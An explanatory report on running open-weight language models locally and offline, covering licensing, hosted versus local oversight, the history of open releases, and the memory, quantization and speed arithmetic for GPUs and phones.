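# Running open-weight language models offline: phones, personal computers and on-premises installations

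## What it means to run a language model offline

A large language model is a program that continues text. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in data centres. The user types into a browser or an app, which sends the text to a company's server and receives the answer. Running a model offline means that the user, or the user's employer, keeps a copy of it on their own machine, which produces every answer without a connection to an outside network. People do this on phones, home computers and the private servers of companies and governments.

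A copy of a language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers adjust billions of them until the model predicts text well. Model names often include the number of weights, so "7B" means seven billion. Using the finished model is called inference, and it works the same way on any machine. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into numbers. It then uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing the user types changes the weights.

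### Open weights and open source

A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to them, or it can publish them. If anyone can download and run the weights, the model is open-weight. Nearly all open-weight models are not open source, although many people call them that. Open-source software comes with the code a programmer needs to rebuild it. Weights are closer to the finished product, because someone with a copy can run and alter them but cannot use them to see what text the model was trained on or to repeat the training.

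The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, approved *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* in October 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, share and modify a system, so developers must provide the training code and a description of the training data as well as the weights. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four labels instead of a single test. "Weights Available AI" includes the weights and the code needed to run the model, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" includes the same things under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, or a detailed description of the data if sharing it is impossible. The top label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires the data itself in every case.

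Almost every model people download is "weights available" or "open weights" rather than open source. The analyst firm RedMonk classified 68 models in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* and found 28 closed, 20 with weights available, 20 with open weights and none that were open source. It left out fully open models, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, as uncompetitive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative wants.

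*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by one of OLMo's builders, describes how much the licences vary. DeepSeek's models carry the MIT licence, which permits nearly anything. Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass $20 million. Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma let the company restrict use remotely, though it would struggle to do so on a disconnected laptop. Google moved Gemma 4 to a permissive licence. Few of these terms have come before a court.

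The weights are enough for somebody who only wants to run a model. The missing training data matters more to anyone who has to vouch for the model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that people who have only the weights may be unable to audit or secure a system fully, because they inherit design decisions they cannot inspect.

### The same request, hosted and local

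Suppose a programmer pastes in some code and asks a hosted model to find its security flaws. The request arrives under an account, so the provider knows at least which customer sent it. The provider can also filter the request before the model answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes classifiers, smaller automated checks, that run on every request to the company's Fable models. They cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user never looked at can trigger a block. The system passes requests that look like offensive hacking to a weaker model and gives no answer to attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The model may also decline a request because of its training.

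The provider can also store prompts and responses. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain both, for up to 30 days when customers use its models through the API (the interface for software). Approved customers can opt out of having their text stored. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated safety checks still run for these customers, and the company is building a system to look for patterns across many requests without showing the text to its staff.

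Providers use records and filters to ban accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. The total shows how routinely a provider bans accounts, but it is a poor measure of dangerous use because it also includes people who signed up from unsupported countries.

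The provider of a hosted model can also withdraw it or change it for every user at once, and Anthropic did both in an episode that began in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government, which had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. The order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), who had a script polling the service, logged his last access at 9:59 that evening. Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier that users could not decline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases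 but caused more false alarms during ordinary coding.

Most model withdrawals are routine. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. It is scheduled to remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026.

Now the programmer puts the same question to a model on her own laptop. The software reads the weights from the disk into memory, splits up her text, runs the calculation and prints the answer. She does not need an account that the model's developer could ban. The developer never receives her prompt, so it cannot log or filter it. The program may well save the conversation, but it does so on her disk. No one can change the weights remotely. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a better version, she keeps the old one unless she downloads the new one. No one can withdraw the model either.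 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, the same month as GPT-5, and gpt-oss will keep working as long as somebody has a copy.

The habit of declining certain requests, one item on the provider's list, partly survives offline. It is in the weights, so it comes with the download, though the new owner can try to train it out. In the Fable episode, the report that had alarmed the government described flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic's own tests confirmed that many less capable models could find them too, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight family. An order like that of 12 June could have stopped an American company from serving such a model, but it could not have disabled the copies already on people's disks.

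### Local is not the same as offline

Who holds a model's weights, whether the machine running it is connected to anything, and who operates that machine are three separate questions. People blur them when they use "local", "private" and "offline" as if they meant the same thing. In this report, a local model is one that runs on hardware the user or their organisation controls, whether or not that hardware is connected to a network. An offline model uses no outside network connection. An air-gapped system sits on a network with no link to outside networks, so somebody has to deliberately carry data and updates in.

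| Case | Who holds the weights | Connected? | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app with a downloaded model, phone in flight mode | The phone's owner | No, until flight mode ends | The owner |
| Home server reachable from the internet | The server's owner | Yes | The owner |
| A bank's private servers | The bank | To the bank's network, and perhaps beyond | The bank's IT staff |
| Classified government network | The agency, or a vendor that supplied a copy | Only to machines inside | The agency or its contractor |

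Turning on flight mode tests whether a phone app runs its model locally. An app that relies on a hosted model stops working, while one that has the weights on the phone keeps working. Once the phone reconnects, though, the app can upload, download and update as its maker chose. Some language models on phones also have closed weights. Apple's, for example, are stored on the device, but Apple decides what happens to them.

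The home server runs its model locally, but it is not offline. If its owner sends it questions from a train, the prompts cross the internet much as they would to reach a hosted service. If she has set it up carelessly, strangers can use it too. Similarly, when a model on a desktop computer has a web-search tool, inference is local but the search queries go over the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, also offers hosted models, so using it does not guarantee that the model is running locally.

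At the bank, the third question matters most. The model's developer no longer controls how the model is used, but the bank has most of the powers the developer would have had. It can log every prompt, put a filter in front of the model, block an employee's access, and replace the model over a weekend. To an employee, this looks much like a hosted service run by a different operator. The same is true on the classified network, where the machine is isolated from outside networks but the user may be watched more closely than any OpenAI customer. Whether a machine is connected to the internet therefore doesn't determine whether someone other than the user oversees it.

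Using an open-weight model does not necessarily mean running it locally, because companies rent out access to these models just as they do to closed ones. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests over the internet to hosting companies' servers, had open weights.

### From a leak to a steady supply

Widespread offline use of language models began with a leak. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March a link to an unauthorised copy appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, complied, but the files were already on BitTorrent, where no single host could remove them.

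A week later Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook with its weights stored at four bits each to save memory. He had written it in an evening, and Willison (2023) recalls in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that Gerganov added, "I have no idea if it works correctly." The program did work, and Willison ran the 7B model on his laptop that night and the 13B model the next morning. Meta rated the 13B model above GPT-3 on most tests, and Willison estimated that running GPT-3 would take several processors costing $8,000 or more each. Within days other people had the 7B model working on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Willison wrote that companies like OpenAI had previously had some limited control over how people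 used such models, but now "even those controls are gone".

After that, developers released weights on purpose. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and the French company Mistral released a 7B model that September. The main suppliers changed after January 2025, when China's DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has eight entries before R1, including four from Meta and two from Mistral. Of the nine entries after R1, eight are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

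Open-weight models have continued to appear at the same pace in 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Meta replaced Llama with a new model, Muse Spark, in April, and later added an open-weight version. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open models over the summer and decided against it. The largest of these models are far too big for a laptop, but an organisation with its own servers can still run them. llama.cpp, which began as an evening's project, reached version 1.1 in November, and many of the programs people use at home run models with it.

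### Why people bother

Privacy is a common reason to run a model locally, even though hosted models are easier to use and the best of them are stronger. A hosted provider can promise by contract not to keep a customer's text, but such contracts have exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for its no-retention terms, and Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Fable. If prompts never leave the building, the user doesn't have to rely on a provider's promise, but the prompts are then only as safe as the building's own security.

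Saving money is a weaker reason to run a model offline than it first appears. Once someone owns the hardware, each answer costs little more than the electricity, which benefits people who use the model heavily and steadily. But the hardware is expensive, and the prices of hosted models have fallen fast. When Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,411 developers about their difficulties with open models, the most common was high infrastructure or computing costs, at 27%.

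Reliability can mean working where there is no signal. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on the handset. Reliability can also mean that the model stays the same, which matters to a business that has tested one version and does not want to retest whenever its supplier changes the model. Independence from the supplier is a related motive. The Fable shutdown strengthened the case for it, because customers who had done nothing wrong lost the model in an evening and got it back 19 days later.

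People who have a model's weights can change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples, such as medical notes or text in a minority language. OpenAI used to sell hosted fine-tuning as a self-service product, but it has been closing that service in stages since May 2026. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs.

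## How a model is made to fit on local hardware

A machine's memory capacity mainly determines whether it can run a language model. Its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory, mainly determines how fast the model generates text. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of whether a model will fit and how fast it will run.

One example is Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, on a used RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2020. The card has 24 GB of its own memory and reads from it at about 936 GB per second.

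### Memory and speed

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. A byte is eight bits, so:

*memory for the weights, in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8*

At 16 bits each, 27 billion weights take 54 GB, more than twice what the card holds. At 4.5 bits they take about 15 GB and fit. Real files are slightly larger. Popular AI's *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (2026) lists 54.7 GB for the 16-bit version and 17.1 GB for Q4_K_M, a widely used four-bit version. Q4_K_M averages about five bits per weight because it keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision.

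To write one token, the processor has to use nearly every weight. The chip has a little very fast memory of its own, but billions of weights don't fit there, so the processor fetches them from the card's main memory again for each token. For a single user, that sets a ceiling:

*highest writing speed, in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

An RTX 3090 can generate at most about 60 tokens per second with a 15 GB model and 55 with the 17.1 GB file. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, measured 42 tokens per second with a four-bit version, which is about three quarters of the maximum if the file was the 17.1 GB one.

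Some shortfall is normal because memory rarely delivers its rated bandwidth, and the processor has to convert the compressed weights back into ordinary numbers before using them. Each token also takes hundreds of separate calculations, with short gaps between them in which the processor reads nothing.

Poor software can reduce speed much more. For TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026), a blogger ran the 17 GB version on a Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip. The chip's memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second limits the model to about 48 tokens per second, but it generated only 14. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, generated 28.6 on the same machine with a file of the same size. The blogger blames software not yet adapted to the new model's attention design. That explanation is doubtful because Qwen3.6-27B already had the same hybrid design, according to 88plug's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16*.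 But software is still the most likely cause, since the machine and file size were the same.

Generating more tokens per second doesn't always mean a shorter wait, because some models use more tokens per answer. In the same test, Qwen3.8 needed about 1,000 tokens for an answer, and Qwen3.6 needed 2,000 to 3,300. In the blogger's example, Qwen3.8 generated tokens more slowly but finished in 67 seconds, while Qwen3.6 took 72.

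### The key-value cache

The weights are not the only thing in memory. A language model has attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it. For every token, such a layer calculates lists of numbers known as keys and values. It compares the current token with the earlier keys to work out how much each earlier token matters, and then combines the earlier values in those proportions. Recalculating all the keys and values at every step would waste a great deal of time, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the conversation:

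*cache size, in bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens*

The 2 is there because the software stores both keys and values. The number of heads is how many keys each layer stores per token, and the head dimension is how many numbers are in each key.

According to Qwen, Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 use full attention, each with four key-value heads of dimension 256. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens needs about 2 GB, and the model's full native length of 262,144 tokens needs 17 GB, as much as the compressed weights.

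If all 64 layers used full attention, the full context length would take 69 GB. Instead, 48 of them use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size running summary rather than a record of every token. This summary can lose details from early in a long text, so designers commonly include some full-attention layers.

With the 17.1 GB file loaded, the RTX 3090 has roughly 7 GB left. That is enough for about 100,000 tokens of cache, minus whatever the software needs for images and temporary results. The cache also slows text generation, because the processor reads it along with the weights for each new token. At 100,000 tokens, it adds 6.6 GB to each read and lowers the maximum speed from 55 tokens per second to about 40. Users can save space by storing the cache at lower precision. Hugging Face's *Bonsai 27B gguf* describes a four-bit cache, which takes about a quarter of the space.

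### Why reading is faster than writing

Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 27B model needs about 54 billion operations per token. An RTX 3090 can do at most around 70 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, enough for about 1,300 tokens per second. When it generates text for one user, however, memory bandwidth limits it to 60 tokens per second or fewer, leaving more than 95% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

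When reading a prompt, the software has all the tokens from the start, so the processor can fetch each weight once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens. By the figures above, once about 20 tokens share each fetch, arithmetic, rather than fetching weights, limits the card's speed. Writing cannot work this way, because the model needs each token before it can calculate the next.

Anand (2026), in *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10*, measured how fast Inkling 2 Mini reads and writes text on a small desktop computer built around Nvidia's GB10 chip. The American company Thinking Machines released this open-weight model in November 2026. The computer read a 32,000-token prompt in 9.7 seconds, or about 3,300 tokens per second, and wrote at 101 tokens per second.

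Separate users can also share fetches. When Anand sent four requests at once, the machine generated 196 tokens per second in total, or 49 for each request. Someone using a laptop alone has no other users to share fetches with, but hosted providers share them across far larger groups, which helps them keep prices low.

### Quantization, step by step

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which reduces both the memory a model needs and the bytes the processor reads per token. A simple four-bit method splits the weights into blocks of 32. In each block, it divides the largest absolute value by seven to get a scale. It then divides every weight by that scale and rounds the result to a whole number between −7 and 7, which fits in four bits.

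Suppose a block contains the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, and its scale is 0.10. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores 7, −3, 1 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies these numbers by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the largest weight is unchanged and the smallest has become zero.

Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is why the sizing example uses 4.5 bits. Larger blocks would reduce that overhead, but a single unusually large weight would then make rounding coarser for more of its neighbours. MXFP4, an industry-standard four-bit format, keeps blocks of 32 but gives each an eight-bit scale, for 4.25 bits per weight. olka-fi's *Inkling Small MXFP4* used it to shrink a 276B model from 532 GB to 163 GB. It compressed only the experts, which hold about 95% of the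 weights, and left the more sensitive parts at 16 bits.

Some quantization methods are more accurate than rounding each weight to the nearest value. Some of these run sample text through the model and adjust the rounding so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. Others, such as Q4_K_M, use more bits for the layers most affected by rounding.

Most people who run models at home download the compressed model as a GGUF file, a format that llama.cpp's developers introduced in 2023. A single file holds the compressed weights and their scales, the table for splitting text into tokens, and a description of the model's design. In a name like Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits, K is a family of methods that also compresses the scales, and M marks the medium-sized mix of precisions. The program that loads the file must still support the design it describes. The blogger at TerminalBytes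 first tried Qwen3.8 with an old copy of llama.cpp, which stopped with the error "unknown model architecture: 'qwen35'".

All of this happens to a finished model, but a developer can instead prepare the model for rounding during training. In the usual approach, known as quantization-aware training, the software rounds the weights before each calculation but applies each correction to a more precise copy. Training then favours weights that still work after rounding. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the company trained most of that model's weights in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, and published them in the same form. Ollama's *inkling-2-mini* therefore advertises "no quantization loss". This is true in that no better 16-bit original exists, but the same model might have been stronger if trained at 16 bits.

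### What the rounding costs

Rounding to 8 bits shifts a weight by at most 1/254 of the largest weight in its block, compared with 1/14 at 4 bits. The resulting loss is usually so small that testers often use an 8-bit copy in place of the original. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2* does this in testing a 2.5-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B.

The four-bit result in the table comes from a user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*. It is a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The bottom two rows are for Bonsai 27B, a pair of models that the company PrismML made from Qwen3.6-27B. LM Studio publishes PrismML's averages over 15 benchmarks.

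| Bits per weight | Compared with | Result | Tested by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4, mixed | Original Qwen3.8-27B | 0.57 percentage points lower on MMLU | One user | *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound* |
| 2.5 | 8-bit Qwen3.8-27B | No measurable loss on three benchmarks | Its maker | Hugging Face |
| 1.7 | 16-bit Qwen3.6-27B | Average of 80.5, down from 85.0 | Its maker | LM Studio |
| 1.1 | 16-bit Qwen3.6-27B | Average of 76.1, down from 85.0 | Its maker | LM Studio |

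Four bits looks like a good choice for a model of this size. The evidence for going lower comes mostly from companies promoting their own compressed models, and the 2.5-bit result is surprisingly good. Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini* gives reason for more caution. Unsloth, which also publishes compressed models, checked how often its versions of the model ranked the same token first as a reference file with the original four-bit expert weights. The 17.6 GB version agreed with the reference 98.0% of the time. The 8.5 GB version, nominally two-bit, agreed 90.6% of the time, so its first choice differed at about one position in eleven. Many of those differences will be harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, but a long task has thousands of positions where one could matter.

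Small models seem to tolerate rounding less well. Bartlett mentions a 2B model built to choose among options. Its four-bit version made the same choice as the full-precision model only 91% of the time. He recommends the 8-bit file, which is still only 2 GB.

The losses are also uneven across tasks. In PrismML's tests, the 1.7-bit model lost 1.9 points in mathematics but 6.0 in using tools and carrying out multi-step tasks. At 1.1 bits, the loss on those tasks grew to 14 points. The TerminalBytes blogger had a similar experience with a nominally one-bit Qwen3.8. It answered a geography question correctly, but when asked for a one-line command, it wrote one that worked and then spent 400 tokens going through alternatives without settling on an answer. That 6.7 GB file averages about two bits per weight, because labels like "one-bit" describe the most heavily compressed parts.

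The 1.7-bit Bonsai model stores each weight as −1, 0 or +1, with a shared scale for each group of weights. A choice among three values carries about 1.58 bits of information. Together AI's *Ternary Bonsai 27B* gives the total as 1.71 bits per weight, which is what a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights would produce. By the memory formula, the model should take 5.8 GB. The file is 7.2 GB, about the size it would be if each weight took a full two bits, a format that is simpler for software to unpack.

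PrismML's Bonsai 2 27B applies the same idea to Qwen3.8-27B. Bartlett ran it on an RTX 3090, where it needed about 8.5 GB of memory with a context of 8,000 tokens, so it would fit on a 12 GB card. It generated 77 tokens per second, compared with 42 for the four-bit version. The bandwidth formula gives a ceiling of 130 tokens per second for a 7.2 GB file, so Bonsai 2 falls further short of its ceiling than the four-bit version does. This is expected because the gaps between calculations don't get shorter when the file is smaller.

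Bartlett then gave both versions 47 messages to sort. For each message, the model had to pick a tool, a mode and a scope, meaning whether the message referred back to something earlier. The four-bit version got all three right for 19 messages and Bonsai 2 for 12. With only 47 messages, a gap that wide would occur by chance more than one time in ten even if the versions were equally good. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pattern of errors. The two versions tied on tools, and Bonsai 2 did slightly better on mode. But Bonsai 2 got the scope right for only 18 messages, compared with 28 for the four-bit version, and 23 of its wrong answers were the same mistake.

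PrismML reports that Bonsai 2 keeps 98.2% of the original model's average score across 14 benchmarks. Bartlett points out that this result and his own can both be right. PrismML let the model reason before it answered, while he turned reasoning off, and an average over 14 benchmarks can stay high even if the model gets much worse at one narrow skill. Anyone who relies on a heavily compressed model for a particular job has to test it on that job.

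### Mixture of experts

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, which means it uses essentially all of its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Most of the weights in a layer belong to the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately after attention brings in information from other tokens. A mixture-of-experts model divides this part into many smaller networks, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token, and the software runs only those with the highest scores. Training the router and experts together determines which experts process which tokens, and the experts rarely correspond to subjects like law or chemistry.

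In Inkling 2 Mini, the router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*. The model has 26.4 billion weights, of which 3.4 billion are active for any one token. Unusually, the middle 12 of its 24 layers run three times for each token. The extra passes need no extra storage, but the processor has to read those layers' weights again each time, so Thinking Machines counts 5.4 billion weight uses per token.

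The published Inkling 2 Mini model takes about 20 GB, or roughly six bits per weight on average. All of it has to be in memory because any of the experts may be used for the next token, so it needs about as much memory as Qwen3.8-27B at similar precision. But each token involves only 5.4 billion weight uses, which at six bits each means reading about 4 GB. On an RTX 3090, that limits speed to about 230 tokens per second, four times the limit for Qwen3.8's 17.1 GB file. The true limit is probably somewhat lower, because the parts of the model used for every token tend to be stored at the highest precision.

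RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) lists a measured speed of 152 tokens per second on one RTX 3090 with a modified copy of llama.cpp. That is 3.6 times Bartlett's result for Qwen3.8.

Inkling 2 Mini generates tokens faster than Qwen3.8-27B, but it uses more of them. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives the two models the same score on its combined index of benchmarks. Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, compared with 110,000 for Qwen3.8-27B. This counts against Thinking Machines' claim that the repeated layers help the model reach the right answer in fewer tokens. At the speeds measured on the RTX 3090, Inkling 2 Mini would still finish such a task sooner, in about 17 minutes compared with about 44 for Qwen3.8, ignoring the slowdown as the cache fills.

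Performance on tests of factual knowledge depends mostly on a model's total number of weights, not on how many are active. Thinking Machines found that extra passes through the middle layers improved results on long texts but not on these tests.

If a mixture-of-experts model is too large for the graphics card, its owner can leave the experts in the computer's slower main memory or in flash storage. The model will run, but the slower memory limits its speed. Some people do this without needing to. Bartlett reports that a laptop owner sped up a 35B model from 14.7 to 32.5 tokens per second by moving the experts from the main processor to the graphics processor.

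### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many questions and the developer fine-tunes the student on the answers. If the developer can access the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, the student can also learn from those. They carry more information than the answer alone, because they show which other tokens would have been nearly as good.

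Alongside R1, DeepSeek published six distilled models ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most generated with R1. R1 has 671 billion weights and is far too big for a home computer, but the smallest distilled model fits on a phone.

Unlike quantization, distillation produces a different model with fewer weights. The smaller model can learn the larger model's way of working through mathematics problems more readily than all of its facts, which the smaller model has less room to store. The two methods combine well, and people commonly quantize a distilled model before running it.

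### Speculative decoding

Generating text for one user leaves most of the processor's arithmetic capacity idle, and speculative decoding uses some of it. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt, so it reads its weights from memory once for the whole group.

In Anand's setup, the draft model proposes seven tokens at a time. The software keeps those that come before the first one the main model rejects, then adds one token from the main model, so each step yields between one and eight tokens. According to vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, the method preserves the main model's output behaviour because the main model checks every guess. The draft model needs extra memory.

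Anand's machine could write 101 tokens per second because it produced more than one token at a time. Its GB10 chip reads only about 273 GB from memory per second, so at 4 GB per token, writing them one at a time would have limited it to about 70 tokens per second.

The gain from speculative decoding depends on how often the draft model's guesses are right. Code is full of predictable sequences, so it can be much easier to guess than other text. Bartlett tried a draft model with Qwen3.6-35B, a mixture-of-experts model, on an RTX 3090. It wrote Python at 1.64 times its normal speed but a short translation at only 0.41 times, and the overall gain was only 9%. Ollman's *From 25 to 283 tok/s* reports tests on two of the same cards. Speculative decoding helped raise a dense 27B model from 25 to 100 tokens per second for one user, but it made Qwen3.6-35B slower. Mixture-of-experts models tend to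 gain less because each guessed token may need different experts, and the processor then has to fetch more weights to check the guesses.

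## Language models that live on phones

A phone has less memory than a gaming computer and reads it more slowly. *LEVER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical phone's memory at around 10 GB, which a language model must share with the operating system and every open app. Flash storage, where a phone keeps its apps and photos, holds far more but delivers only about 5 GB per second. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 57 to 60 GB per second from main memory on a Xiaomi 15, a high-end phone from 2024. That is about twelve times as fast as flash, but a sixteenth of the RTX 3090's rated bandwidth.

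The formula for writing speed also applies to phones. Qwen2.5-7B actually has 7.6 billion weights, which take up about 4.3 GB at 4.5 bits each. At 60 GB per second, the phone can read them 14 times a second, so it can write at most 14 tokens per second. Cai and colleagues measured 13.2 tokens per second. A model with 27 billion weights would manage about four, if it fitted in memory.

### Three processors for two jobs

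A phone's chip contains a main processor, a graphics processor and usually a neural accelerator (NPU), which is built for the large matrix multiplications in AI models. All three share the same memory. Cai and colleagues tested which of them suits language models best, using four Xiaomi and OnePlus phones with Qualcomm chips from 2023 to 2025. They ran five open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion weights, compressed to four bits, in five programs. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on a OnePlus 15, reading 256 tokens and writing 256. A millijoule (mJ) is a thousandth of a joule.

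| Processor and program | Reading, tokens per second | Writing, tokens per second | Energy per token read | Energy per token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor, llama.cpp | 300 | 56 | 15 mJ | 97 mJ |
| Graphics processor, llama.cpp | 755 | 50 | 11 mJ | 140 mJ |
| Neural accelerator, Qualcomm's GENIE | 1,464 | 23 | 6 mJ | 320 mJ |

The neural accelerator processed the prompt nearly five times as fast as the main processor but generated the answer less than half as fast, using more than three times the energy per token. Processing a prompt is mostly arithmetic, which the accelerator does best. Generation speed depends on how fast the chip can read memory, and the accelerator in the Xiaomi 15 normally reads only about 40 GB per second. The main processor also has to send it hundreds of small calculations for each token, which added about 13 milliseconds per token in one test. The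 software usually prepares the accelerator for a fixed maximum length of text, so a short conversation runs as slowly as a long one. Preparing for 4,096 tokens instead of 16 slowed Llama 3.2-1B from 62 to 47 tokens per second.

Better software can remove much of this disadvantage. MLLM, a program that rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its weights, wrote 34 tokens per second on the same accelerator and used slightly less energy than the main processor. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a sample of text, rose from 18.1 to 23.0. Software also affects reading speed. On this accelerator, llama.cpp read only 115 tokens per second because it left the fastest part of the chip idle, and it produced garbage with two of the larger models.

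A phone could in principle process the prompt on the neural accelerator and generate the answer on the main processor. An app that uses only one program and one processor will usually do one of these jobs badly.

### Battery and heat

In *MNN-AECS*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran 20 conversations with Qwen2.5-1.5B on three phones, which used 6% of the battery on a Xiaomi 15 Pro, 16% on a Huawei Mate 40 Pro and 25% on an iPhone 12. The phones drew 8 to 10 watts while the model ran. At those rates, a full charge would last about two hours and 40 minutes of continuous use on the Xiaomi and about an hour and a half on the iPhone. Running the model on fewer and smaller processor cores reduced energy use by 23% on average, with no loss of speed.

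Larger models use more energy. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. Each model summarised a short text 30 times, in no more than 100 tokens, on the phone's main processor. Qwen2-0.5B used about 50 joules per summary and Gemma-2-9B more than 300. Even the largest model would use only about 0.3% of the Xiaomi battery in the previous test, which holds roughly 95,000 joules, on one summary. The wait was a bigger problem, since the models with 8 and 9 billion weights took well over ten seconds per summary.

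Another language model graded the summaries. The larger models generally wrote better ones, but Ehsani and colleagues concluded that models with more than about 3 billion weights don't suit interactive use. Several of the models they tested date from 2024, so newer ones of the same size probably write better summaries. The size limit should stay accurate for longer, because it comes mainly from memory bandwidth.

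The exception was OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion per token. Only Qwen2-0.5B ran faster or used less energy. But OLMoE needed more memory than the 3B model because all of its experts had to be loaded. Switching between two four-bit formats barely changed energy use. The format with the smaller files was slightly slower because the processor had to do extra work to unpack the weights.

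All of these figures overstate how well the phones would perform in long use. Ehsani and colleagues let their phones cool for 200 seconds between runs, and Cai and colleagues started each test with the battery below 28°C. Phones have no fan, so during long use the chip has to slow down to stay cool. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Huawei engineers, write in *EnerInfer* that the back of a phone should stay below 42°C for comfort and that several requests in a row can push it towards that limit.

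The same team found that running a text-polishing model on a phone took about 1.4 times as much of the phone's power as sending the text to a server. But the default settings ran the neural accelerator and the memory at full speed, which was often unnecessary, since people read only about five tokens per second. Slower settings cut those components' power use by 44%, and the phone still wrote more than ten tokens per second. Slower settings help less with models that reason at length before answering, because the user has to wait for thousands of tokens that they may never read.

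### Running a model from flash

A model too large for a phone's memory can stay in flash, but then the phone has to reread it for every token. Llama-3.1-8B occupies about 4.5 GB at four bits per weight, so reading it at 5 GB per second should take 0.9 seconds. On a OnePlus 12, Wang and colleagues measured 0.99 seconds for the reading and 1.08 seconds for the whole token. A 14B model took 2.1 seconds per token.

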